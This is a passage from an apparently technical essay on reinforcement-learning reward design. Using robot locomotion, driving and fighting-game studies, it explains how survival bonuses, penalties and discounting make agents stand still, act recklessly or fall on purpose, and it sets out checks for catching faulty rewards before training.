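Humanoid is a widely used simulation of a two-legged robot that should walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. According to the current documentation, Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, the robot's reward at each step is 5 for staying upright, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus small penalties for effort and hard contacts. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds, or 15 seconds, and a fall ends it.

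Ignoring the small penalties, a robot that stands still for the whole episode earns a reward of 5,000. One that walks at 1 m/s without falling earns 6,250, only a quarter more.

Suppose the standing robot never falls and the walking robot falls with the same probability q on every step. Without discounting, the walker can expect to last about

(1 − (1 − q)^1000) / q

steps. At 1 m/s it earns 6.25 per step, so it needs 800 steps to match the 5,000 for standing. It falls short of that when q exceeds about 0.046%, which amounts to a 37% chance of falling at some point in the episode.

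Discounting increases the risk of falling at which walking is still worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, standing is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. Each step of walking at 1 m/s adds 1.25 but puts that 500 at risk, so the break-even risk of falling is 1.25/500, or 0.25% per step. At that rate, the robot has a 92% chance of falling within 1,000 steps.

| Walking speed | Total reward without a fall | Break-even chance of a fall, γ = 1 | Break-even chance of a fall, γ = 0.99 |
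|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 5,625 | 21% | 71% |
| 1 m/s | 6,250 | 37% | 92% |
| 2 m/s | 7,500 | 58% | 99% |

In the duel, discounting encouraged waiting because it shrank the distant tie penalty. Here it shrinks the future bonuses that a fall would forfeit.

A robot that walks well should therefore earn more by walking than by standing, but a robot early in training can earn far less. Each metre forward is worth about 83 points. A robot that lurches forward half a metre and falls after 60 time steps earns about 342 points, compared with 5,000 for standing. Training can easily settle on standing before the robot has learned to walk, much as the Pommerman agents could stop using bombs.

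### Augmented Random Search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) ran into this problem in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*. Their very simple training method, Augmented Random Search, makes small random changes to a policy, tests each change and its opposite, and moves the policy towards the changes that scored best. The longer version of the paper, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), reports that survival bonuses led the method to policies that made the simulated robots stand still for 1,000 steps. The researchers thought these policies were probably local optima, meaning that every small change lowered the score although much better policies existed. The method had to try policies that fell early to discover walking, but the bonus discouraged such policies.

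They suspected that earlier designers had added the bonus for policies that choose their actions partly at random. That randomness keeps the robot moving despite the bonus. The policies in Augmented Random Search always choose the same action in the same situation, so a robot that has learned to stand still has no random actions to make it move.

The researchers subtracted the survival bonus during training and restored it when they scored the finished policies. Without the bonus, standing earns slightly less than zero, and the beginner's half-metre lurch earns about 42. The best Humanoid policy trained this way averaged 11,600 under the full reward, more than twice what standing earns. Some runs still failed, and some humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards.

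The bonus had also made published results hard to interpret. Other researchers had measured how quickly their methods reached a score of 2,500 or 5,280 on Humanoid. A robot can reach 2,500 by standing for half an episode, and under the current formula, a score of 5,280 requires an average speed of only 0.22 m/s. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000, which requires about 0.8 m/s.

An automated search for better rewards also favoured small survival bonuses. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) trained up to 1,000 agents per search with different weights on the parts of the standard reward. For Humanoid agents judged by distance travelled, the best weights under one learning algorithm were 0.06 for survival and 0.91 for speed. For those judged by the standard score, which includes the full survival bonus, they were 0.03 and 0.87.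 Training with a small bonus may therefore be better even when the goal is a high standard score. The pattern was weaker for Ant, a four-legged robot, for which the best weights in one search were 0.46 for survival and 0.73 for speed.

### Stopping in front of obstacles

Some recent designs keep the survival bonus small. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) gives 0.05 for survival and up to 5 for matching the commanded forward speed. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) gives 0.75 and up to 7 for the same two terms. But a small bonus doesn't remove the incentive to stand still, because other rewards can also encourage it.

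Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. Their reward has no survival bonus, yet the robot tended to halt in front of the hardest obstacles to avoid falling. With only the usual reward for matching the commanded speed, it never crossed. That reward is

exp(−e² / σ²),

where e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity and σ sets how quickly the reward fades. A robot that approaches slowly is still far from the commanded speed and gets little of it. Meanwhile, a robot that halts can collect up to 3.1 per step for staying upright and turning at the commanded rate, provided that the command is not to turn.

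Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 per step whenever the robot's forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. A robot that slows down to place its feet carefully therefore gets the same bonus as one that keeps up full speed. Suppose the command is 1 m/s, σ is 0.5 m/s and the robot advances at 0.4 m/s. Ignoring penalties, it earns about 3.57 per step without the bonus and 5.07 with it, compared with 3.14 for halting. The bonus raises the highest risk of an immediate fall at which advancing is still worthwhile from 12% to 38%.

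Explicit penalties for falling can be far larger than the per-step reward for moving. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) subtracts 200 when an episode ends in failure, as much as a robot earns in 200 steps of perfectly matching the commanded speed. With such a penalty, a robot must be more skilled before moving becomes worthwhile, though it won't necessarily stand still.

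Sometimes a robot stands still because the designer has asked for something impossible. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) tried to teach a simulated humanoid to lift one leg by rewarding it for copying a hand-made sequence of poses, with a large penalty for failure. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and none of Bora's seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration made it stand on one leg.

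The poses were at fault. With the leg raised, they put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied them would have fallen over. Bora corrected the poses by tilting the supporting leg 20 degrees, and fed them directly into the commands to the joints. The raised foot then stayed off the ground for the whole movement, even without a learned policy. A policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward alone tilted the leg by only 1 to 3 degrees, so the robot needed help finding the movement as well as corrected poses.

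### Charges for effort

An effort penalty can make a robot sluggish even when it is in no danger of falling. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) penalized simulated robots for the total turning force of their motors. A robot dog that was supposed to run did about as well with a penalty weight of 0.01 as with none, but with a weight of 0.1 it moved very slowly. The higher weight worked well when the dog only had to walk, so designers can't assume that a weight that is safe for one task will be safe for another.

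Their remedy was to save energy only where doing so wouldn't reduce the task reward. At each update, the algorithm calculates one direction of change for the task, g_R, and another for energy, g_E. It then replaces the energy direction with

g_E − [(g_R · g_E) / (g_R · g_R)] g_R,

which removes the part that would help or hinder the task. This holds only approximately, for small updates. In simulation, the method cut energy use by 64% on average compared with training without an energy penalty, and task performance stayed about the same.

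Designers can also introduce the penalties gradually. In *GeCCo* (2025), a legged robot learns to place its feet at a series of targets. Some penalties start at zero and grow with the difficulty level. The level rises when the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode and drops when it completes fewer than five, so a robot that starts failing returns to an easier level with smaller penalties. The episode also ends if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, so it can't keep collecting rewards by standing still.

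*Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) adds an energy penalty only after the robot has learned to climb. The robot's designers started from the same trained policy and continued training it with five penalty weights. Mean energy for climbing one step fell from 740 joules with no penalty to 505 with the largest, but the robot climbed less reliably. The designers compared runs in which the robot climbed the same number of steps, because a robot that hardly climbed would otherwise have looked efficient.

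A third option is to keep the penalties small. *S2M-Trek* (2026) trains a robot to carry loose balls on a plate. Its penalty for sideways and forward movement of the balls has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.5 for matching the commanded speed, because the designers didn't want the penalty to make the robot stand still.

### Cars that never set off

In driving, the penalized event is a collision instead of a fall, and the duel's break-even formula applies with no tie penalty. Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a trip and nothing for staying parked. If it loses 100 points for a crash, driving scores better than staying parked only if the car crashes on fewer than half its trips. If it loses 1,000, the limit drops to about 9%, so a learner that crashes on one trip in ten scores best by never moving. Designers can use the same comparison to check a collision penalty before training.

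Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, penalized the agent specifically for failing to set off. Their simulated car had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that kept braking. It received a reward of 100 for arriving and −50 if it collided, ran out of time after 7,500 steps, or drove less than 3 metres in the first 500 steps. Each metre of progress also earned it a reward, which fell steadily from 5 at the start to 3 at the time limit.

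The researchers wanted the car to finish quickly and not wait until the cars ahead had passed the finish, because it could then complete the trip without using its observations. They kept the reward of 3 per metre throughout so that the car could still slow down for traffic when necessary.

The early deadline also solves a problem with discounting. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.999, so a penalty of 50 counts as about 0.03 at the start if it comes after 7,500 steps, and about 30 if it comes after 500. But the deadline no longer applies once the car has driven 3 metres, so the car can then stop while the final penalty is still far away.

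Grabowsky and colleagues trained one driving agent with other vehicles sometimes missing from its view, without telling it when. It braked more and kept a greater distance from the car ahead than an agent trained with correct vision. In tests with a car ahead hidden, it either crashed or waited until time ran out. When the researchers told another agent which vehicles might be missing, it braked less and generally followed more closely, so better information reduced caution without any change to the reward. All the agents trained with the early deadline, so the experiment doesn't show how much the deadline helped.

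### When falling over pays

A penalty on every step can cause the opposite failure, in which the robot ends the episode as soon as it can. As with the constant rewards discussed earlier, the sign determines whether long episodes are an advantage. If the robot's average net reward per step is m and the episode would otherwise be long, a fall gives up about m/(1 − γ) in future reward. When m is negative, the robot gains by falling unless the fall penalty is larger than the total net penalty it avoids. At γ = 0.99, a net penalty of 1 per step adds up to 100, so a fall penalty of 50 isn't enough to keep the robot upright.

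A simplified Humanoid shows how changing one number can produce standing, walking or falling. Suppose effort costs 0.1 per step, γ is 0.99, and a beginner can walk at 1 m/s with a 2% risk of falling on each step. It can also throw itself down, which takes ten steps. The table gives the expected return for different constant rewards per step:

| Constant reward per step | Stand | Walk | Fall on purpose |
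|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 490 | 206 | 47 |
| 0 | −10 | 39 | −1 |
| −5 | −510 | −129 | −49 |

With a per-step bonus of 5, the beginner does best by standing still. With no constant reward it should walk, and with a per-step penalty of 5 it should fall. If practice lowers the risk of falling to 0.1% per step, walking with the bonus is worth about 560, more than standing. Walking with the penalty is worth about −350, so even a skilled walker should fall on purpose.

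A designer can create such a per-step penalty by accident. *PhySA* (2026) transferred a reward function from the simulated Humanoid to the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid robot. The survival bonus required a height of at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 stands 0.793 metres tall, so it never received the bonus and lost 10 on every step instead. After the researchers scaled the height requirement to the robot's body, it received the bonus on 94.1% of steps. *PhySA* doesn't report that the G1 learned to fall, but a per-step penalty that large would encourage falling if a fall ended the episode.

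### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Most of these robots have no opponent, although robot air hockey is an exception. A robot crossing stepping stones, for example, has no rival that could learn to exploit its timidity or whose mistakes it could wait for. Tasks like this can't produce the standoffs that arise when two agents each want the other to attack first.

Sometimes the designer wants the robot to stand still. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) treats withstanding disturbances as a necessary skill for a humanoid. When told to stand, Bora's robot crept forward, because the reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was 85% of its maximum at 0.2 m/s. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed whenever the command was to stand, which cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

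A real fall can also break the robot or hurt someone, whereas losing a game affects only the agent's score. A robot may be right to stay off a beam it would probably fall from, even if trying to cross would earn a higher score in simulation. Before calling that robot passive, a designer has to weigh the damage from a fall against the value of getting across.

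## How agents change when designers change the rewards

Most of the agents described so far trained under a single reward, so it is hard to tell what made them timid or bold. A few teams have trained several agents for the same game under different rewards. Their comparisons come closest to showing cause and effect, although most of these teams changed several things at once and few measured how often each agent attacked.

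### Penalties for conceding

In Roller Champions, the team sport on a skating track, Iskander and colleagues penalised each team by its opponents' reward times a multiplier m, which they set to 1, ½ or 0. If each exchange ends with one side scoring, and avoiding the exchange is worth 0, then by the break-even formula a team needs an m/(1 + m) chance of scoring to break even.

The multiplier, m, also affects how long a team should keep the ball. Extra laps before shooting make the goal worth more points, but a team that loses the ball also loses its progress. Suppose a team can score one point now or skate another lap and score two, but its opponents score one if it loses the ball on the way. Each point scored adds 2 to the team's reward, and each point conceded subtracts 2m. If the team completes the lap and scores with probability q, the extra lap is worth 4q − 2m(1 − q) on average, compared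 with 2 for shooting now. The lap is the better choice when q exceeds (1 + m)/(2 + m).

| Penalty multiplier | Break-even chance in an exchange | Chance needed for the extra lap | Observed play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 67% | Cautious and defensive, never tries for multi-point goals |
| ½ | 1/3 | 60% | Balanced, often tries for them and defends well |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | Quickly learns to score them, slow to learn defence |

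The agents changed in the direction the arithmetic predicts. But Iskander and colleagues describe the styles mainly from watching the agents and counting points scored. They report no matches between the three agents, so the cautious one may have been the best at winning. It was still a poor fit for a studio that wanted computer players to be fun as well as competitive. None of the agents could see the score or the time, because the designers wanted to reuse them in several game modes, so a team that was losing near the end could not know to take more risks.

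Removing the penalty weakened defence and also gave opposing teams a reason to collaborate. If neither team loses anything when the other scores, both can earn more by letting each other score. Iskander and colleagues found that self-play helped to prevent this.

In robot air hockey, the same equal weights had the opposite effect. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that agents with equal rewards for scoring and conceding were reckless. They kept the mallet near the centre of the table, lunged for the puck and let in goals, especially against unfamiliar opponents. Orsula therefore made the default agent, SpaceR's balanced version, slightly more defensive:

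| Version | Scoring | Conceding | Causing a fault | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | ⅔ | −1 | −⅓ | 0.6 |
| Aggressive | 1 | −1 | −⅓ | 0.5 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −⅓ | 1 (never attack) |

Agents with the same break-even chance of 0.5 were thus cautious in one game and reckless in the other. The formula gives the chance of success an attack needs to break even, but its actual chance depends on the game and the opponents. An agent may also overrate its attacks because they worked against the opponents it trained with.

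The defensive version's threshold of 1 assumes that waiting is safe. In practice, even that agent has some reason to score, because a goal ends the training episode and the agent can no longer concede. It also can't just hold the puck, since leaving it on its own side for more than 15 seconds is a fault.

Orsula didn't play the three versions against each other, so there is no measure of how much the rewards changed their style. The balanced agent beat the competition's standard opponent by an average of 6.1 goals to 0.2 over 20 matches. This is weak evidence of its strength, because an agent trained only against the standard opponent beat that opponent by 14.5 to 0.1 but lost to the balanced agent by 14.3 to 0.7. For the tournament, Orsula combined all three versions into one player that switched to the aggressive version when it was behind and to the defensive one when it was well ahead.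 It came second of seven teams.

### Agents that held back when the reward favoured action

Early Roller Champions agents could choose actions that were currently impossible, such as a move that was still recharging. Training was unstable, and when it included penalties for conceding, it eventually produced agents that did nothing. Iskander and colleagues say that action masking, which removes impossible actions from the agent's choices, is essential for successful training, but they give no figures for the runs without it.

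The designers blame superstition, in which an agent links a reward or penalty to an action that didn't cause it. The whole team shares each penalty, so a player who attempts an impossible pass just before the opponents score receives a penalty right after the attempt. The designers also based each update on more play, which helps such coincidences average out. The agents had failed to learn that they could do better than doing nothing under these rewards, since a team that scored against idle opponents would have gained at least 2.

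Masking costs little if the game can already tell which actions are possible.

*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents for Blade & Soul. Sometimes an agent has no skill available, for example because an opponent has stunned it, and has to pause. The designers masked unavailable skills and dropped these forced pauses from the training data, but kept the pauses that the agent had chosen. The agent then needed 70,000 training steps to win 80% of its matches against the game's built-in opponent, compared with 170,000 when the forced pauses stayed in.

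A much older study, from 2004, found timid play under a reward designed for aggression. Graepel, Herbrich and Gold, in *Learning to Fight*, trained agents for the Xbox game Tao Feng. The aggressive reward was 0.7 times the damage dealt minus 0.3 times the damage taken, so an exchange of blows was worthwhile if the agent dealt more than three sevenths of the damage it took. The agent chose each action with a probability proportional to

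e^(βQ),

where Q is its estimate of the action's return. A smaller β makes the agent experiment more.

With β = 2, the agent still preferred defensive actions and lost about 0.2 reward per second, compared with about 1 for random play. With β = 1, it learned more slowly but discovered the value of attacking after about 30,000 rounds of training, and eventually gained 0.1 per second. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Graepel and colleagues suggest that the first agent was stuck in a local optimum and hadn't explored enough to find the attacks it needed. However, they show only one learning curve for each setting.

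Another agent was trained with a peaceful reward, which penalised damage to either fighter. With β = 2, it learned to avoid all damage by sidestepping and blocking, partly by exploiting gaps in the built-in opponent's rules. At this setting, two nearly opposite rewards led to mostly defensive play. A designer who sees no change after making a reward more aggressive may therefore need to increase exploration instead of changing the reward again.

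### Time, health and distance in Blade & Soul

The Blade & Soul designers measured the effect of their rewards on style more directly. Every agent received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus a reward for changes in the two fighters' health, also on a scale of 10. The designers then changed three weights to make one agent aggressive, one balanced and one defensive:

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
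|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty per step (0.1 seconds) | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Weight of the penalty for distance | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a match | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against a baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Record against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

With the 6:4 weighting, the defensive agent gains from an exchange of blows only if it deals more than 1.5 times the damage it takes.

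Without discounting, the aggressive agent's time penalty of 0.008 per step would add up to 14.4 over a full match of 1,800 steps, more than the reward for a win. But the designers used a discount factor of 0.995, so the agent's discounted future penalties never total more than 0.008/0.005 = 1.6, about a sixth of the reward for an immediate win. For the balanced agent, the undiscounted total is 7.2 and the discounted maximum is 0.8.

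Discounting also keeps the time penalty from making a quick loss the better choice. Ignoring health rewards, an agent that is certain to lose receives −10 if it loses at once. Holding out for three minutes brings −24.4 without discounting, but only about −1.6 with it. With discounting, losing at once would be better only if the time penalty exceeded 0.05 per step, about six times the aggressive agent's.

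The effect on style was large. The defensive agent's matches ended, on average, a tenth of a second before the time limit, so nearly all must have run to the end. Since all three weights changed together, it is unclear from the results how much each contributed.

The defensive agent won 63.2% of its 1,000 matches against the baseline, slightly more than the aggressive agent did, though a designer watching it might well call it passive. Its lead over the aggressive agent could be partly luck. The baseline had trained without the style rewards and only against its own earlier versions, while the three agents also trained against one another, so their wins may reflect more varied practice rather than better rewards.

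Against professional players, the aggressive agent was far more successful. Two former world champions won only one of their ten games against it in a preliminary test. It then won both its games at a live event. But the comparison covers only 34 games, and the champions chose how many to play against each agent. The designers also learned from interviews that human players need breaks between bouts of fighting, which the aggressive agent didn't allow. They had delayed the agents' actions by 230 milliseconds on average to match human reactions, but made no similar adjustment for fatigue. All the fighters belonged to a class that specialises in close combat, which may also have favoured aggression.

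Another experiment suggests that rewarding caution can limit what an agent learns. The designers trained some agents only against opponents of their own style and others against all three styles, then tested them against unfamiliar agents of the other two styles. Defensive agents won 56.5% of their games if they had trained only against other defensive agents, and 75.3% if they had trained against all three styles. For aggressive agents, the range of training opponents made almost no difference (64.7% and 64.8%). The designers attribute this to attackers forcing any opponent to fight back, which gives them much the same practice whoever they face. Designers who want a cautious agent therefore have reason to include bold opponents in its training.

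### Over-correction in fighting games

A remedy for passivity can also make an agent reckless or rule out patient strategies that work. In *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, agents received 1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss and −1 on every step, so a delay of 1,000 steps cancels out the reward for a win. The designers considered the step penalty necessary but don't report how the agents behaved without it.

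These agents also had different rewards for hits. The aggressive one gained 100 for each hit and lost nothing for being hit. The balanced one gained 100 for each hit and lost 50 for being hit, because it got stuck in poor policies when the two were weighted equally. A third gained 100 only for hitting an opponent in the middle of a move. All three ended up with similar tactics, starting with uppercuts and then throwing projectiles, so changing the reward doesn't guarantee a change in style.

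The designers trained three more agents by first rewarding them for behaving differently from one another, and then rewarding only wins and losses. They left out the step penalty at this stage because it might have ruled out strategies that win when time runs out. In a tournament, the new agents won 60 of their 90 games against the three trained with the step penalty. The aggressive agent had the worst record of the six, with 12 wins and 38 losses.

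The step penalty may not have caused that gap, since the two groups also differed in their early training. The agents trained without the penalty weren't generally passive, either. One attacked relentlessly, and the only ties in the tournament were five games between two of these agents. Whether the penalty is necessary may therefore depend on the training method.

Designers still use rewards to discourage stalling. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Super Smash Bros. Melee, a game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. An agent earned 1 for taking one of its opponent's lives, 0.01 for each percentage point of damage it dealt, and a small reward for moving towards its opponent. It lost 0.1 for every second it spent far from the platform, the same penalty as for taking ten percentage points of damage. Another penalty discouraged it from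 grabbing the platform's edge in certain situations.

Two features of the training limit the side effects. Each agent's reward was its own score minus its opponent's, so the two couldn't both gain by repeatedly approaching each other. The training games had no time limit, so neither could run out the clock. The smaller of the two Faynt agents won all 68 of its games against a version of Slippi-AI, an earlier agent, with no reaction delay on either side. But Janati and colleagues didn't test the anti-stalling rewards separately, and their agents had already learned from about 840,000 human games, so it's unknown how much those rewards contributed.

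*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) controls aggression with a number, λ, which multiplies the reward for dealing damage but not the penalty for taking it. The default for Street Fighter II is 3. If all blows do equal damage, an agent with λ = 3 gains from an exchange whenever it lands more than a quarter of the blows, while an agent with λ = 1 has to land more than half.

Human players beat the trained Street Fighter agents fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. The problem may lie more in the training methods than in the weight on damage, although one would expect the same weakness in an agent that undervalues its own health. Li and colleagues don't compare different values of λ, but the agents did defend themselves when humans attacked. Opponents trained specifically to beat the agents also won at least 88% of their games on average,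 whichever standard training method had produced the agents.

### Rewarding only wins and losses in Generals.io

In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the game reached 2,048 turns, with no discounting. Its break-even probability was therefore 0.5, as it was for the 2017 StarCraft II agents that never won a game.

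The rules make waiting less attractive than it was in StarCraft, where an agent could fly its buildings to safety. Every 50 turns, each ordinary square produces a new unit for its owner, so a player that waits falls behind one that expands.

The designers also made early attacks easier. On a full-size board, the two bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never captures one by accident. The first training games started with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, and over five stages the distance grew to 17 to 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. It could therefore learn from nearby bases that a capture wins the game, and only later had to find a base across the board. The designers say training at full distance from the start was ineffective, but give no figures.

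After seven days of training on four processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial on the public server. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The agent evidently did not need a tie penalty, though its training took a lot of computing and a curriculum designed for this game.

To test whether shaping would have helped, the designers trained eight smaller agents that differed only in their rewards and random seeds. Four received a reward only for the game's result. The other four also received a potential-based reward for having more land and a larger army than the opponent, with the potential set to zero at the end of the game.

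The shaped agents were weaker on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training. By round 5,000, after about a day, they won 75% of their games against the unshaped agents, and by round 10,000 they won 65%. At round 10,000, the agents were level in two of the four pairs, and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 Elo points. This is the best-controlled comparison of rewards among these studies, but it measures playing strength, not how often the agents attacked.

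In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent to imitate strong human players and then improved it by self-play. When they rewarded only the game's result, the agent spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. When they added potential-based shaping, it built up an advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped version.

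Since potential-based shaping shouldn't change the best policy, the unshaped agent's recklessness was probably a failure of learning, like the timidity of agents that give up attacking too early. More training may be enough to fix it. The 2026 agent, which trained longer and never received a shaping reward, won 22 of 23 games against the final 2025 agent and lost the other because of a connection failure. But it also had a different network and didn't start from human play, so longer training doesn't fully explain the result.

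Shaping may also have caused a weakness. Straka and Schmid describe a game in which their agent kept capturing castles, which produce new units, without reacting to an attack. They say the agent sometimes got stuck on one activity, and they don't attribute this to the reward. But castles had the largest weight in the shaping potential, 0.4 compared with 0.3 each for land and armies, so the agent may have learned to overvalue them.

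## Checking a reward before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training, by hand or with a few lines of code. In the earlier duel with bonuses, suppose W = L = 1, the tie penalty is 0.5, each valid action earns a bonus of 0.005, and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose also that the agent would win 70% of its attacks, so a designer whose goal is winning would want it to attack.

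Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight "sanity checks" for rewards. They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and applied the checks to ten of them in detail. A reward is faulty if it fails any of four checks: it uses an unsafe form of shaping, ranks outcomes differently from how people would, implies the wrong tolerance for risk, or contains a loophole. The other four checks look only for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

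The last of these matters because nobody can calculate a return without knowing the discount factor and what ends an episode. Only one of the ten publications fully described both, along with the reward and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

### Scoring hand-written policies

The first check is to write a few simple policies, calculate their returns, and see whether they rank in the order the designer wants. Four policies are enough to expose the fault in the duel. One is a random policy, which waits, moves or attacks with equal probability on each step.

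| Policy | Games won | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0.493 | 2.000 |
| Hide until time runs out | 0% | 0.493 | 2.000 |
| Act at random | 70% | 0.407 | 0.415 |
| Attack at once | 70% | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The two policies that never win, doing nothing and hiding, have the highest returns. Random play scores slightly higher than attacking at once because it collects a few more bonuses before it happens to attack. Doing nothing and hiding score the same here only because the opponent never attacks. Their scores would differ in most games, so scoring both is worthwhile.

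Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes earns about 501 and the parked car earns 0. The researchers had to assume a route length and a speed, but no reasonable assumption would make the parked car score as high.

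The same comparison shows that these driving rewards encourage recklessness and that the duel's reward encourages waiting. Knox and colleagues left out discounting because they were asking whether each reward described the task correctly. A designer who also wants to know what the agent will learn should repeat the sums with the discount factor used in training.

Checking a reward by hand is hard in complicated tasks. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check a driving reward manually for every unintended incentive, and it found no comprehensive automatic method. More recent systems automate parts of the check. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many candidate rewards for a racing game. The system measures how well each candidate agrees with stored preferences between earlier agents, then trains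 new agents only on the best ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories (records of what happened in an episode). This avoids computationally intensive training, but it requires a trusted reward for comparison and a large, varied set of trajectories.

### Would a good player take that risk?

The second check is to calculate the break-even win probability and ask whether a good player would use it as the threshold for attacking. The faulty duel fails this check because its threshold is 0.744, so an agent that wins 70% of its attacks earns more reward on average by settling for a tie.

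This check can find a fault that the ranking misses. If the designer removes the bonus, attacking at once returns 0.4 and hiding returns −0.003, so the four policies are in the right order. But the break-even probability is still 0.498, compared with 0.25 without discounting, so an agent that wins 40% of its attacks would get a higher return by hiding than by attacking at once.

Knox and colleagues describe a more general version, which they call the indifference point. The designer picks a safe outcome that the agent can get for certain, and a good and a bad outcome of taking a risk. If G is the return from each outcome, the indifference point is the probability p that solves

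G(safe) = p × G(good) + (1 − p) × G(bad).

In the duel, the safe outcome is a tie, worth 0.493 including bonuses. An immediate win is worth 1.005 and an immediate loss −0.995, so the break-even win probability is again 0.744. This version also works for rewards with no simple formula, as long as the designer can estimate their returns.

Only two of the nine driving rewards had ranked the parked car above the crash. One was for crossing a road junction. It gave 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision, and subtracted 0.01 per step. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until time ran out. The indifference point is therefore

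p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.83.

A designer should convert the probability of success that a reward requires into units that people can judge. For example, a reward that favours driving only when a car is at least 83% likely to complete a crossing is less cautious than it may sound. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward would favour driving even if the car crashed about once for every five successful crossings, or once every 110 metres.

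The other reward was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of one crash per 1.02 kilometres. The researchers roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

### A budget for bonuses

The third check is to add up the most an agent could collect in bonuses without winning and compare it with the terminal rewards. As calculated earlier, the duel's bonuses total 0.497 with discounting and 2.5 without, while a win earns 1.

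Designers can use the break-even formula to limit the bonus. A total of B in bonuses raises the break-even probability by about B/(W + L), which is B/2 here, so every 0.1 in total bonuses adds about five percentage points. A designer who will accept a rise of five points can set the bonus as high as 0.001 per action at γ = 0.99, or 0.0002 without discounting. An agent that wins 70% of its attacks will prefer attacking at once to never attacking only if the bonus is below about 0.0041.

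The total should include every bonus the agent could earn at the same time, over the full length of the game. It can leave out bonuses the agent earns only by making real progress, because a waiting agent can't collect those.

### Loops that earn reward

The fourth check is to look for a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a positive total reward. In the duel, a step left followed by a step right earns 0.01 and changes nothing except the time remaining. A designer should ignore the clock when looking for these loops, because otherwise no situation ever repeats.

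Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, found a less obvious loop. They trained a simulated robot to find the place shown in a photograph and then give a stop command. They began with a reward from earlier work, which had five parts:

- 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal
- 5 more for stopping there while facing within 25 degrees of the goal
- a reward for each metre closer to the goal, lost again when moving away
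- a penalty of 0.01 per step
- inside the one-metre circle only, a reward for turning towards the goal, lost again when turning away

The mistake is in the last part, which did not penalize the robot for turning away once it was outside the circle. The robot learned to enter, turn towards the goal, leave, turn back and repeat, without ever stopping.

A designer could have found this by hand calculation. The turning reward is measured in radians, so a quarter turn earns 1.57. If one trip around the loop takes 12 steps and includes one rewarded quarter turn, the rewards for distance cancel, and the trip earns 1.57 for the turn minus 0.12 for the steps, or 1.45. Seven trips earn more than the 10 available for stopping correctly. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, which allows 83 trips, worth about 120 before discounting.

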